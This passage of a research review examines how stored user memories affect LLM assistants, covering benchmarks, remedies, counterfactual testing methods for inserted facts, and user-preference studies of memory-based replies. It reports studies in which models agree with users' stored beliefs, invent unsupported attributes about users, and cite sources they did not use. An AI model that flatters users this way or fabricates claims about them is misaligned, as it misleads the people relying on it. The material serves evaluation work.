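A stored fact can narrow an answer without appearing in it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with a standing profile, with retrieved conversations, with both, and with neither. To measure narrowing, they combined 100 requests for advice with 50 invented users. They collected about 20 possible suggestions per request and marked those that would be useful to each user. GPT-5.4's answers covered 87.4% of the useful suggestions without any user context and 34.2% with the profile.

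The model left out different suggestions depending on the user's gender, age and physical health. The missing suggestions would also have suited the user, who has no way of knowing that the model left them out. Still, someone may prefer a few well-chosen ideas to a long list.

The profile did more harm than retrieval on all three of the study's measures, including irrelevant references and sycophancy. On questions whose answers didn't depend on the user, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0 out of 100 for avoiding irrelevant references when it had the profile, and 99.6 when it had only retrieval. Retrieval had an advantage in this comparison because a separate step first decided whether the question needed a search, while the profile was always in the prompt. Developers could run the same kind of check before inserting a profile. Results also varied widely between models, and GPT-5.4 scored 86.3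 with the profile.

To test whether the profile's content caused the sycophancy, Wang and colleagues reversed the user's stated preference. The model's reply switched sides in 94.8% of cases.

### How profiles increase unwarranted agreement

Agreeing with a user is an error only when the user is wrong or the matter is open. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim such as a factual statement, a moral judgement or an opinion of the user's own work, and labelled in advance how well founded each claim was. A reply failed only if it went along with a claim that called for correction or doubt. The table shows how different kinds of context changed the average failure rate of 14 models, in percentage points.

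| Context before the user's message | Change |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The profile, then 32,000 tokens of the user's past conversations | +3.53 |
| The profile, then 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| Past conversations that reveal a person, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding alone | −1.45 |

The user's own profile raised the rate of unwarranted agreement for every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so the effect doesn't come just from having a profile in the prompt. Conversations, however, increased unwarranted agreement even when they came from a different person, perhaps because their social tone affected the reply.

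The profile had less effect when other text separated it from the message. One remedy for under-use, repeating important facts just before the question, may therefore increase unwarranted agreement when those facts describe the user's beliefs and background. It is probably still worth doing for a fact such as an allergy.

This 7-point rise is far smaller than PersistBench's failure rates, but the figures are not directly comparable. PersistBench pairs a neutral question with a belief selected through a search for ones likely to distort the answer, and it counts the worst of three replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put the doubtful claim in the message itself, so models often agreed with it even without a profile. The weakest did so in up to 48% of cases. Their 7-point figure is a better estimate of the effect of adding a profile for a typical invented user. Neither test measures how often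 this happens to real users, whose profiles may contain little about their beliefs.

### Facts about the user that nobody supplied

Models also add details about users that aren't in the memory store. In *The Personalization Mirage*, each of 12 models received three facts about an invented user and wrote six kinds of text, including a dating profile and a description of the user's apartment. A judge model sorted 143,616 claims about the users by whether they restated a given fact, followed from one by a single common-sense step, rested on a stereotype, or had no basis. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims rested on a stereotype or had no basis.

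The rate was 27% when the model recommended a birthday gift, which it could base on a stated hobby, and 59% when it described the apartment. Describing a stranger's home from three facts requires inventing most of it, so the models were partly doing what the prompt required. A more careful assistant would say that it was guessing or ask for details. The 27% rate is more relevant to ordinary advice, although most regular users would have more than three facts on record.

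Asking the models to check their own claims was a poor way to compare them. Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% of its claims as going beyond the evidence, while the separate judge flagged 48.7%. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them, but the uncertainty is large and there may be no real relationship. Self-checking was more useful within a single model, because the claims a model flagged were more likely to be unsupported than its other claims.

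Invented claims matter more if the software stores them. In a small pilot with two fictional users, most models added about 5 to 15 inferred attributes to the user's record in each of eight rounds, and the models that added the most attributes rarely removed any. The prompt included an instruction to preserve earlier entries, so the pilot exaggerates how permanent such guesses would be.

Litvak and Liu found that stored facts increased the share of replies with made-up information. They also counted how often replies mentioned that relevant information about the user was missing. Every model did this less often with stored facts than without them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average fell from 1.76 missing details mentioned per reply to 1.09.

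The stored facts also reduced harmful advice from every model, for example from 19.0% to 13.0% of replies for Llama 3.3 70B. They reduced sycophancy too, in DeepSeek V3's case from 20.3% to 6.7%. These facts differ in kind from those in PersistBench, where the result appears to be the opposite. A stored belief gives the model something to agree with, but a medical history may give it a reason to object. In one case, a 67-year-old in remission from prostate cancer wants help with a letter refusing vaccines. The cancer history is a good reason to question this plan before writing the letter. With the stored facts alone, Claude Sonnet 4 noted the history but still drafted the letter.

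Litvak and Liu then organized the stored facts under six headings, such as health, time, personal history and feelings, and marked each gap as unknown. With this layout, Claude Sonnet 4 held back the letter and first asked whether the user had consulted their oncologist. The share of replies containing made-up information fell from 11.7% to 4.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 8.3% to 2.3% for DeepSeek V3. All five models mentioned more unknowns, about twice as many on average. Usefulness typically fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, because the models more often asked questions before giving advice. Neither the headings nor the "unknown" labels had the full effect alone.

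### Remedies and their effects

The simplest remedy is to give the model rules for using stored facts. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two extremes. One told models to ignore memories by default, and the other stated that "A personalized response is always better than a generic one." Each reduced one type of error but increased the other. They then automated the rule writing. A language model read replies to 20 cases of each type along with the judge's comments, revised the instructions, and repeated the process.

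The resulting rules require the model to separate facts it needs for the answer from those that should affect only its tone and those it should leave out. They also forbid treating "the user's subjective beliefs, preferences, or controversial opinions as factual truth". On average across five models, no other set of instructions reduced over-use more without making the models miss more helpful facts. But most of the improvement came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick remained highly sycophantic.

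Another remedy rearranges the facts without changing them. Hannoon and colleagues had a language model sort each PersistBench list under headings such as health, employment and finance. With eleven fixed headings, leakage fell by an average of 5.7 points across seven models. When the sorting model could add its own headings, such as family, leakage fell for every model, by an average of 8.8 points. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate dropped from 69.0% to 55.0%. Missed helpful facts also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. Dividing the headings into subheadings helped less, reducing leakage by an average of 4.2 points.

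The gain is modest, but the sorting takes little work because it doesn't depend on the question, so the software could do it when it stores each fact. Sorting works best when a fact clearly belongs to one area of life. It barely reduced sycophancy, which stayed at around 95%. A heading can show that a belief about meetings concerns work, but not whether the belief is correct.

Models can also reason about relevance before they answer. When Wang and colleagues had them first consider whether the profile and retrieved conversations were necessary, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references rose from 15.6 to 91.0. It was apparently harder to stop the facts from influencing answers than to stop models from mentioning them. GPT-5.4-mini's coverage of useful suggestions rose only from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% without user context, and its score for resisting sycophancy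 rose from 20.3 to 48.0, compared with 99.5 without user context.

RP-Reasoner, a method from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, instead considers what the user probably meant. It compares possible intentions using Bayes' rule:

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) · P(i | m)

Here i is a possible intention, q is the user's question and m is the set of stored preferences. The first factor on the right is the chance that a user with that intention would have written this question. The second is how plausible the intention is given the preferences. To estimate the first factor, the model predicts how the user would have phrased each intention and compares that with the actual question. Someone who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have mentioned rhythm, so a plain request for sleep audio suggests that the preference doesn't apply. The method ranks the intentions on each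 factor and picks the one with the best combined rank.

In RPEval's cases with several preferences, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly 24.0% of the time, compared with 6.7% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 1.3% for a plain prompt. It also got 73.4% of real failures collected from a commercial assistant entirely right. The paper describes this as resolving about 80% of the bad cases, but a plain prompt already got 48.2% right, so the method added about 25 points. A prompt that told the model to judge whether each preference applied got only 12.6% right, much worse than the plain prompt. Drawing attention to the preferences may have made the model more likely to use them.

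Other fixes have reduced over-use but weakened recall. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of reviewing or compressing memories after retrieval. The most effective raised scores on OP-Bench by up to 20.0% but often made the assistant worse at answering questions about the user's past, by up to 8.5%.

Controlling which beliefs reach the prompt may work better against sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues recommend not storing problematic beliefs, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarizing profiles differently or leaving them out when a task calls for correction. For example, an assistant could use the engineer's dislike of stand-up meetings when helping them plan their own week, but leave it out when they ask whether such meetings work.

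## Testing whether an inserted fact changed the answer

Suppose an assistant has stored that a user is vegetarian, and it suggests a lentil curry when the user asks what to cook. It might have suggested the same dish to anyone. To find out whether the stored fact made a difference, a developer has to change only that fact and see whether the replies change.

Several easier checks don't establish whether an inserted fact changed the answer. A model that correctly answers "Am I vegetarian?" may still not use that fact elsewhere, since KnowAct showed that models often don't act on preferences they can recall. Even if a log shows that the fact was in the prompt, the model may have ignored it. A model can also reply correctly without help from the memory store. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that traces the errors of memory systems, describes a question about the colour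 of blood exposed to air. The system retrieved a memory about the birthplace of fortune cookies, and the model correctly answered bright red.

### Comparing replies with and without the fact

In a with-and-without comparison, the same model answers the same question with the user context in the prompt and then without it. Suppose a team does this for 200 dinner requests, using the fact that the user is vegetarian, and counts the suitable replies. Without the fact, 70 replies are suitable (35%), and with it, 130 are (65%). The effect of the fact is 30 percentage points, not 65, because 35% of the replies were suitable without it.

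The 30 points are a net figure. The same totals could come from these results:

| | Suitable with the fact | Unsuitable with the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable without the fact | 55 | 15 |
| Unsuitable without the fact | 75 | 55 |

Here the reply changed from unsuitable to suitable for 75 requests, and from suitable to unsuitable for 15. The team should read those 15, because the inserted fact may have misled the model in some of them.

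Both versions need the same model, settings, instructions and earlier messages, so that the inserted fact is the only difference. The version without the fact also has to leave out any clues to it. If the fact is that the user is vegetarian and the profile still mentions a favourite vegetarian cookbook, the model can infer the diet, and the measured effect will be too small.

The same method can measure overuse. For 200 requests for help with cover letters, the team would count replies that mention the user's diet or seem to rely on it. Ideally, the count would be the same for the two versions.

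### Allowing for chance

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model given the same prompt twice can suggest lentil curry once and beef stew the next time. If every request had a 35% chance of a suitable reply, two runs without the fact would produce one suitable and one unsuitable reply for 45.5% of requests on average (2 × 0.35 × 0.65). One changed reply is therefore weak evidence that the fact had an effect. A team can measure this random variation by running the version without the fact twice.

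Developers can reduce this variation by making the model always choose the most likely next token. But they then see only one of the replies a user might get, and the results may still vary between runs. Du (2026) reran 1,200 wrong answers with this setting in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, and ten did not recur.

Collecting several replies to each request is usually better than collecting one. If two of five replies are suitable without the fact and all five are suitable with it, the effect for that request is 60 percentage points. The team can then average the effects across requests. Extra replies make the estimate for each request more reliable, but the test still needs a wide range of requests, because asking about Friday's dinner 200 times shows little about how the assistant handles restaurant bookings or packed lunches.

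Because each request appears in both versions, the significance test should compare them in pairs. With one reply per version, McNemar's test uses only the requests whose verdict changed:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of requests that improved and c is the number that got worse. If the fact had no effect, changes in both directions would be equally likely, and z would be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time. In the example, z is (75 − 15) / √90, or 6.3, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. With only 20 requests, the same 30-point effect might come from eight improvements and two losses. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about 11% of the time.

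When there are several replies per request, the team can use a paired bootstrap, as Xia (2026) does in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. The software draws requests at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It calculates the average difference in that new set, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages give a range for the effect. For the 200 dinner requests, the range would be about 22 to 38 points.

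Testing many facts at once also produces false alarms. Xia uses Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are several comparisons. With five comparisons, for example, the strongest result counts only if chance would produce it less than 1% of the time, instead of 5%.

### Using the comparison to decide what to store

*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses with-and-without comparisons to decide whether an assistant should store a fact at all. In the paper's example, a user asks for a restaurant that would suit a vegetarian colleague. The assistant wrongly records that the user is a strict vegetarian, so three weeks later it won't help the user find a steakhouse for their own birthday.

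Before storing a candidate memory, ConMem writes three possible future requests. The memory should help with one of them and make no difference to another. In the third, the memory could do harm, for instance because it concerns a different person. The model answers each request with and without the memory. A judge model then picks the better reply without seeing the memory or knowing which reply used it. Another model, which does see the memory, decides whether it caused the difference.

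The software turns these verdicts into points. A helpful effect on the relevant request adds 1 point, an unnecessary reference in the irrelevant one subtracts 0.5, and a harmful effect on the risky one subtracts 1.5. ConMem stores the memory if the average is positive. If the average is zero, another judge decides whether to store it.

Zhang and colleagues tested ConMem on 1,079 candidate memories that users had marked as worth storing or not. A language model wrote the conversations. ConMem made the right decision 75.2% of the time, slightly better than the 72.2% it would have scored by storing everything. It kept 89% of the memories that users wanted stored but rejected only 39% of the others. The average of these two rates was 64.2% for ConMem and 68.0% for MemoryBank, an older system.

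ConMem is not very impressive as a filter. Its accuracy fell to 55.1% without the model that checks whether the memory caused the difference, and this result is more useful for testing. A judge who compares two replies may prefer one for reasons unrelated to the memory, and ConMem can't average out such differences because it uses only one reply per version.

### Swapping the fact for a different one

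A with-and-without comparison can't show whether the model responded to the user's diet or just to a mention of food. Any food preference might lead the model to suggest more vegetables. A swap test checks this by replacing "is vegetarian" with "loves steak" and repeating the same 200 requests.

If the number of replies that suit a vegetarian falls from 130 to 40, below the 70 that the model produced without any fact, the suggestions follow the content of the fact. If 125 replies still suit a vegetarian, the model was probably responding to the presence of a food preference, whatever it was.

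A swap can also reveal an influence that a with-and-without comparison misses. Suppose the model suggests lentil curry both with and without "is vegetarian", so the comparison shows no effect. If swapping in "loves steak" changes the suggestion to steak, the model does take the user's tastes into account for this request, and its usual answer already suited a vegetarian.

Developers can also swap a user's whole history, as Yang and colleagues did with shopping records. In *PRIME*, Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025) examined how much the choice of replacement matters. PRIME personalizes a model with a written summary of the user and extra parameters trained on that user's history. The test used Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. Given nearly 50 replies on average, the model had to pick the one that had persuaded the user.

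Scores were highest with the user's own history and lowest with the history of the most similar other user. They partly recovered as the replacement user became less similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model confidently applies the wrong preferences when given a similar person's history, but relies on general knowledge when the history has little to do with the post. The test had only 41 users, so even the most similar pairs may have found quite different arguments persuasive. Still, a team that reports a swap test should explain how it chose the replacements.

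PRIME beat the same model without personalization even when using a dissimilar user's history. Zhang and colleagues credit this to the reasoning that PRIME adds before the answer. Comparing PRIME only with the unpersonalized model would have made that part of the gain look like an effect of the user's history. However, swapping the histories changed both the summary and the trained parameters, so the test doesn't show how much the text in the prompt contributed.

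Swap tests are easy to get wrong. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used them to find out whether answers came from retrieved documents or from the model's parametric knowledge. They chose a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it in the passages with a false value, and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, they classed the answer as parametric.

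The first version of the test changed the passages but not their titles. A passage could mention 2029 under the title "2016 Summer Olympics", and a model that took "2016" from the title looked as if it had ignored the text. Correcting the titles roughly halved the measured rates of parametric answers, to between 1.2% and 15.7% depending on the model. The same problem arises with user context when the memory store records a user's diet in several places. A team that changes "is vegetarian" in the profile may leave an old chat about tofu recipes among the search results.

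The replacement should also be plausible. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B kept its original answer in 4.6% of cases. When they moved dates by 120 to 200 years, it did so in 16.3%. About a quarter of the larger Qwen2.5-14B's answers included both the new and original values and a statement that the source seemed wrong. Inserting "loves steak" into a profile that otherwise describes a committed vegan could cause a similar problem.

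### Removing one fact at a time

If a profile contains ten facts, comparing replies with and without the whole profile doesn't reveal which of them mattered. Developers can remove each fact in turn. If they have access to the model's probabilities, they don't need to generate new replies, because they can measure how much less likely the original one becomes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score as

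sᵢ = log p(y | C, q) − log p(y | C without cᵢ, q)

Here y is the original reply, C is the full set of inserted facts, q is the question and cᵢ is the fact removed. If removing "is vegetarian" lowers the probability of the lentil curry from 40% to 10%, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. If removing "works as a physiotherapist" leaves the probability at 40%, the score is 0. Qin and colleagues' score for old messages is similar, but it uses the right answer instead of the one the model gave.

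Removing one fact at a time can miss its effect when another entry carries the same information. Suppose the store contains both "is vegetarian" and "never eats meat". With one or both entries, 90% of replies suit the user, and with neither, 35% do. Removing either entry alone makes no difference, so each scores 0, although removing both lowers the share of suitable replies by 55 percentage points. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines the same problem in long documents that repeat a fact.

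One solution is to remove facts in random groups. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove each sentence of the context with a probability of one half, measure the probability of the original reply, and repeat this at least 32 times with different random choices. They then fit the formula

log [p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ

where p is the probability of the reply, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if it was removed, and b is a constant. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. With two equivalent entries about the user's diet, about a quarter of the random selections would leave out both, so each entry would get some of the credit.

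In one example, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence separately would have taken 98. Across three sets of question-answering and summarization tasks, ContextCite matched or beat removing sentences one at a time at identifying the sentences behind a statement. Later methods try to reduce the number of runs further. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are needed to estimate the effects of all individual removals at once.

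Removal has another weakness that swaps largely avoid. If a model can already produce an answer without the passage, removing the passage has little effect, whether or not the model relied on it. For example, if lentil curry is a likely suggestion for anyone, "is vegetarian" will get a low score even when replacing it with "loves steak" would change the reply. When Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could identify the answers that their swaps had classed as parametric, it did no better than guessing on Qwen2.5-7B.

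Some changes work only in combination. Du studied 1,190 wrong answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Du retested each question after adding the missing passages, deleting irrelevant ones, or doing both. Adding passages fixed 197 (33%) of the 600 wrong answers for which some were missing. Deleting irrelevant passages fixed 162 (14%) of all 1,190.

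In 89 cases, neither the addition nor the deletion fixed the answer alone, but the two together did. One question asked where the creator of *Call for Help* works. The model answered LockerGnome at first and again after the addition alone, and TechTV after the deletion alone. It gave the correct answer, TWiT.tv, only after both changes. A team that tests one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

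Du also checked whether prompt length could explain the results. In a separate sample, adding the right passages fixed a larger share of the failures than adding the same amount of unrelated text, by 22 percentage points. An equivalent control for user context would replace "is vegetarian" with an irrelevant fact of similar length, such as "plays the cello".

It was hard to predict from a failure which changes would fix it. Du trained models to predict the outcome of every change from the question, the full context and the wrong answer. Their predictions were correct for every change in 63.7% of failures, compared with 64.6% for always predicting that nothing would help. Different language models also responded differently to the same changes, so a team should repeat its tests after replacing the model.

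### Giving the model exactly the right fact

If removing a fact makes no difference, either the fact doesn't matter for the request or the assistant failed to use it. To help tell which, the team runs an oracle condition, putting the right fact in the prompt in plain words, without the rest of the memory store. If suitable replies become much more common, the fact is useful and the live system isn't making full use of it.

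Xia combines this with three other conditions. The model answers the same questions with no evidence, with the full context, with retrieved evidence and with the oracle evidence. The share of the oracle's advantage that a system recovers is

R = (S_c − S_none) / (S_oracle − S_none)

where S_c is the score in the condition of interest, either full context or retrieved evidence. With accuracies of 20% for no evidence, 50% for the full context and 80% for the oracle, R is (50 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.5. The model has recovered half of the improvement that the right evidence makes possible. If retrieval reaches 65%, R is 0.75.

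Two systems with the same accuracy can gain very different amounts from their context. Suppose both answer 60% of questions correctly with retrieval and 80% with the oracle. If the first answers 10% correctly without evidence and the second answers 50%, retrieval gives the first 71% of the available improvement and the second only 33%.

Xia tested five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. The table shows results for one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, on 200 questions about artificial texts and 200 from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer on a 100-point scale.

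| Questions | No evidence | Full context | Retrieved | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial texts | 0.0 | 53.8 | 97.5 | 90.3 |
| HotpotQA | 24.1 | 73.3 | 59.0 | 76.7 |

With the artificial texts, retrieval worked well, but the model lost much of the evidence when given the full context. In a larger test of this kind, lengthening the context from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered the recovered share from nearly 1 to 0.16. On HotpotQA, the full context did better because the search kept only three chunks and often missed a passage needed to answer the question. A developer would need to improve long-prompt handling for the artificial texts and the search for HotpotQA.

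Retrieval scored higher than the oracle on the artificial texts, so the oracle is not a strict upper limit. The evidence selected for the oracle can leave out a helpful neighbouring sentence. Similarly, the inserted fact "is vegetarian" may omit that the user eats fish when visiting family.

The recovered share, R, becomes unreliable when the oracle adds little. Suppose accuracy is 78% without evidence and 80% with the oracle. A system at 79% gets an R of 0.5, one at 82% gets 2, and one at 76% gets −1, although all three may differ only by chance. If the oracle adds nothing, the formula divides by zero. If the oracle lowers accuracy, a system that scores above the no-evidence baseline gets a negative R.

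Xia therefore calculates R for groups of similar questions and excludes any group in which the oracle doesn't beat the version without evidence. For the 200 HotpotQA questions, this excluded 9 or 10 of 38 groups, depending on the model. All of the excluded groups contained questions that compare two things, for which the models already scored 70 to 78 without evidence. The averages so cover only groups where evidence helped. The rule still keeps groups where the oracle adds only one point, so a team should probably also set a minimum improvement and report all four scores.

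For averages, Xia also sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This makes the averages easier to read but hides cases where the context made answers worse. Those cases matter for user context because they may involve over-use, so the team should look at the unadjusted values too.

Once the oracle shows that a fact would help, the log can show where the live system lost it. MemFail automates this by having GPT-5-mini check whether the system stored the fact, kept its important details and retrieved it, and whether the model then used it. Garg and colleagues give an example of losing a critical detail, in which "deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts" in the memory store. In their tests of four memory systems, most failures came from poor summaries or poor retrieval, except in Mem0, which often failed to store facts from longer texts at all.

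Like KnowAct's reruns, this identifies the step that needs fixing, but it doesn't prove that a correct reply depended on the fact. Some of MemFail's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model can have the right memory in its prompt and still get the answer right by guessing.

### Self-reports, citations and attention weights

Asking the model which memories it used can suggest which facts to test first, but it doesn't replace testing them. The model has no log of the calculations behind its earlier reply, and it generates its answer to this question in the same way as any other text. That answer may include "is vegetarian" because diet is obviously relevant to dinner, even if the model would have suggested lentil curry anyway. It may also leave out a fact that had a less obvious effect.

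A model can quote the right memory in its reply without applying it. In one MemFail case, the memory store contained the fact that Marek gives a carved wooden coin to people who have been his friends for at least seven years. Someone who had known Marek for eight years asked whether they would get one. The model quoted that memory but answered "Probably — but not guaranteed."

Citations have a similar weakness. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of the parametric answers still carried a citation, about the same as for answers that came from the passages. The cited passage could not contain the value in the model's answer because of the swap. Automated checks of whether the passages supported the answer did no better than chance at identifying these cases. A citation to a saved memory can help a user find and correct the entry, but it is poor evidence that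 the entry affected the reply.

Attention weights are easy to collect for an open model, but how well they identify the influential text depends on the model. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues ranked sentences by average attention, the results were close to ContextCite's for Llama-3-8B but much worse for Phi-3-mini. Before relying on attention weights, a developer would have to check them against what happens when text is removed or swapped.

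### A test procedure for a deployed assistant

A team can combine these methods in a test of manageable size:

1. Collect 100 requests that a particular stored fact should affect and 100 that no stored fact should affect. Include some for which the usual answer would be wrong for the user. Before generating any replies, write down what a suitable reply to each request must include or avoid.

2. Save the exact prompt that the live system builds for each request. Make a second version without the fact, or without any user context for the requests that shouldn't need it. Search the edited prompts for other text that reveals what was removed.

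3. For the first 100 requests, add three more versions: one with only the right fact, one with a plausible opposite such as "loves steak", and one with an irrelevant fact of similar length. In the last two, the new fact replaces the original in the live prompt.

4. Generate five replies to each version with the same model and settings. This takes 3,500 replies: 2,500 for the requests that need a fact and 1,000 for the others. If the assistant can search its memory store or the web while answering, control those results too, or the original fact may return to the prompt.

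5. Shuffle the replies and hide from the graders which version each one came from. Graders can still be biased in other ways, so check a sample of their verdicts.

6. Average the five verdicts for each version of a request, then compare the versions with a paired bootstrap. With 100 requests, differences of less than about 10 points may be due to chance. Report the two sets of requests separately, along with how many requests improved and how many got worse.

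7. If the right fact alone helps much more than the live prompt, check whether the fact was in the live prompt. If it wasn't, look for the error in storage or search. If it was, try shortening the prompt or stating the fact more clearly. If the right fact alone doesn't help, use the swap results to find out whether the model ignores the fact or already gives suitable answers without it.

8. If user context changes replies to the requests that shouldn't need it, remove facts singly and in groups to find the cause. Repeat the whole test after any change to the model, the memory software or the instructions.

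## Who judges whether the answer got better

Comparing replies with and without the stored fact "cooks most evenings" can show that the fact changed the reply, but not that the user liked the change. Suppose the user asks for a dinner idea and, because of that fact, the assistant suggests a dal that simmers for three hours. A keen cook might be delighted, but someone who cooks most evenings because they have three children probably wouldn't be.

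For some facts, a grader can settle both questions. For example, any grader can see that beef in a vegetarian's dinner plan is a mistake. For tastes, habits and background, usually only the user can say whether the reply got better.

### What users chose when the memories were their own

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 ChatGPT users to judge replies to questions from their own chat histories. Each participant ran a prompt in their ChatGPT account that produced a profile and a list of recent questions, then added events from the past month. For each question, a similarity search picked nine entries from this material. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote one reply with the nine entries and one without. Participants saw the two unlabeled replies side by side and chose the one they would rather receive.

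The researchers also varied the instructions for using the entries. The conservative version allowed entries only where they would meaningfully improve the answer, the ordinary version asked for them where relevant and appropriate, and the aggressive version encouraged them wherever possible. The last three rows of the table cover only the ordinary instructions. In the cases not shown, users called the two replies about the same.

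| Instructions or model | Preferred reply without memories | Preferred reply with memories | Lead of the reply with memories, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40.6% | 43.3% | +2.7 |
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 38.7% | −3.2 |
| Aggressive | 49.3% | 34.6% | −14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.9% | 44.1% | +9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 30.7% | −28.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.5% | 48.1% | +11.6 |

The 3-point gap under ordinary instructions is too small to be evidence against memory. It could easily be due to chance even if all 821 valid judgements had come from that condition. The 15-point gap under aggressive instructions is harder to attribute to chance.

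The choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Users preferred Gemini's reply without memories almost twice as often as its reply with them, but leaned towards the reply with memories for the other two models. No weighted average of the three models' figures matches the overall figures for ordinary instructions, so the two sets of figures probably cover partly different judgements. The difference between Gemini and the other models is still large.

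These results cover only cases in which memories changed the reply a lot. For each participant, a language model compared about 100 pairs of replies and kept the 15 that differed most because of the memories. In everyday use, more pairs would be nearly identical, so the study can't show how often memory improves or spoils an ordinary answer. The search also inserted nine entries every time, whether or not nine were relevant, so a more selective system might have done better.

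In one of the study's comparisons, a user had asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without memories, the assistant had to ask what "them" meant. With memories that included a plan to watch a Spider-Man trilogy, it suggested one film a night, and the user slightly preferred that reply.

Another user asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The reply with memories noted that this user works best around noon and set aside 12:00 to 2:00. The user judged the reply without memories much better. That reply also planned a last check the next morning, and neither user explained their choice, so the stored fact may not be the reason for this user's preference.

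*PRISM-X* (2026) also found that users did not favour replies written with their details in the prompt. Users compared replies from several models to the same prompt and picked a favourite. The odds of choosing the model with user context in its system prompt were 20% lower than for the generic model. Fine-tuning worked better. A model trained on feedback that included the user's own was 1.7 times as likely as the untuned model to rank first, but a model trained on feedback from people in general was 1.6 times as likely, so most of the gain did not depend on the user's own feedback.

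### How often people agree with themselves

Ten participants in the 87-person study returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of cases. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one reply "much better", compared with 58.6% for "slightly better".

This limits how well any grader can do. Suppose each user has a stable preference, and each judgement matches it with probability r, independently of the others. Two judgements then agree with probability

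r² + (1 − r)²

Agreement of 68% gives an r of 0.8, so even a grader that always identified the stable preference would match only 80% of individual choices. For the "much better" judgements, the same calculation gives about 85%. Ten people are too few for a precise figure, but a team that asks each user once should expect a lot of noise.

### Graders that favour personalized replies

Because the weaker preferences were so unreliable, the researchers tested automatic graders only on 291 pairs where the user had called one reply much better. One grader was GPT-5.2, prompted as an LLM judge with the question, the memories and both replies. Another was Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model, which is a model trained on human choices to score replies. Developers use such scores to train other models.

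| Who chose | Chose the reply with memories | Matched the user's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The users | 45.0% | |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 67.2% | 58.1% |
| Skywork, with the memories in its prompt | 81.1% | 52.9% |
| Skywork, without the memories | 19.6% | 58.8% |
| A rule that never chooses the reply with memories | 0% | 55.0% |

A majority of users preferred the replies without memory, but a team that relied on the GPT-5.2 judge would have concluded that users preferred memory by two to one. Neither grader did much better than the simple rule in the last row, and Skywork did slightly worse when its prompt included the memories.

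Skywork strongly favoured the replies that used the memories when those memories were in its prompt, and strongly favoured the other replies when they were not. It apparently rewarded replies for matching the text in its prompt. An assistant trained on such scores would probably bring up stored facts more often than users want.

The usual precautions don't remove this bias. Hiding which reply had access to the memories makes little difference when the reply itself contains a phrase such as "since you usually relax by watching TV". Swapping the order of the replies left the judge's choice unchanged in 77.7% of pairs, so its verdicts were fairly stable, though often wrong. Its average stated confidence was nearly the same when it matched the user (76.6 out of 100) as when it didn't (73.8). When the researchers gave it explicit criteria and told it not to favour a reply just for being longer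 or more personal, its accuracy rose only to 59.6%.

### A grader trained on users' choices

The researchers then trained a small model on the users' own judgements. A language model read groups of ten pairs along with the users' choices and proposed criteria that might explain them. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 12 features, such as the difference in length or whether the personal assumptions in a reply had support in the memories. The model combines them as

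p = σ(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)

Here p is the probability that the user prefers the reply with memories, xᵢ is the value of feature i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The features are on a common scale, so their weights can be compared. The last column shows how the odds change when a feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

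| Feature | Weight | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| More headings in the reply with memories | +0.646 | 1.9 |
| Greater relative length of that reply | +0.571 | 1.8 |
| Relevance of the memories to the question | +0.386 | 1.5 |
| Personal assumptions justified by the memories | +0.323 | 1.4 |
| Assuming more about the user than the question establishes | −0.201 | 0.8 |

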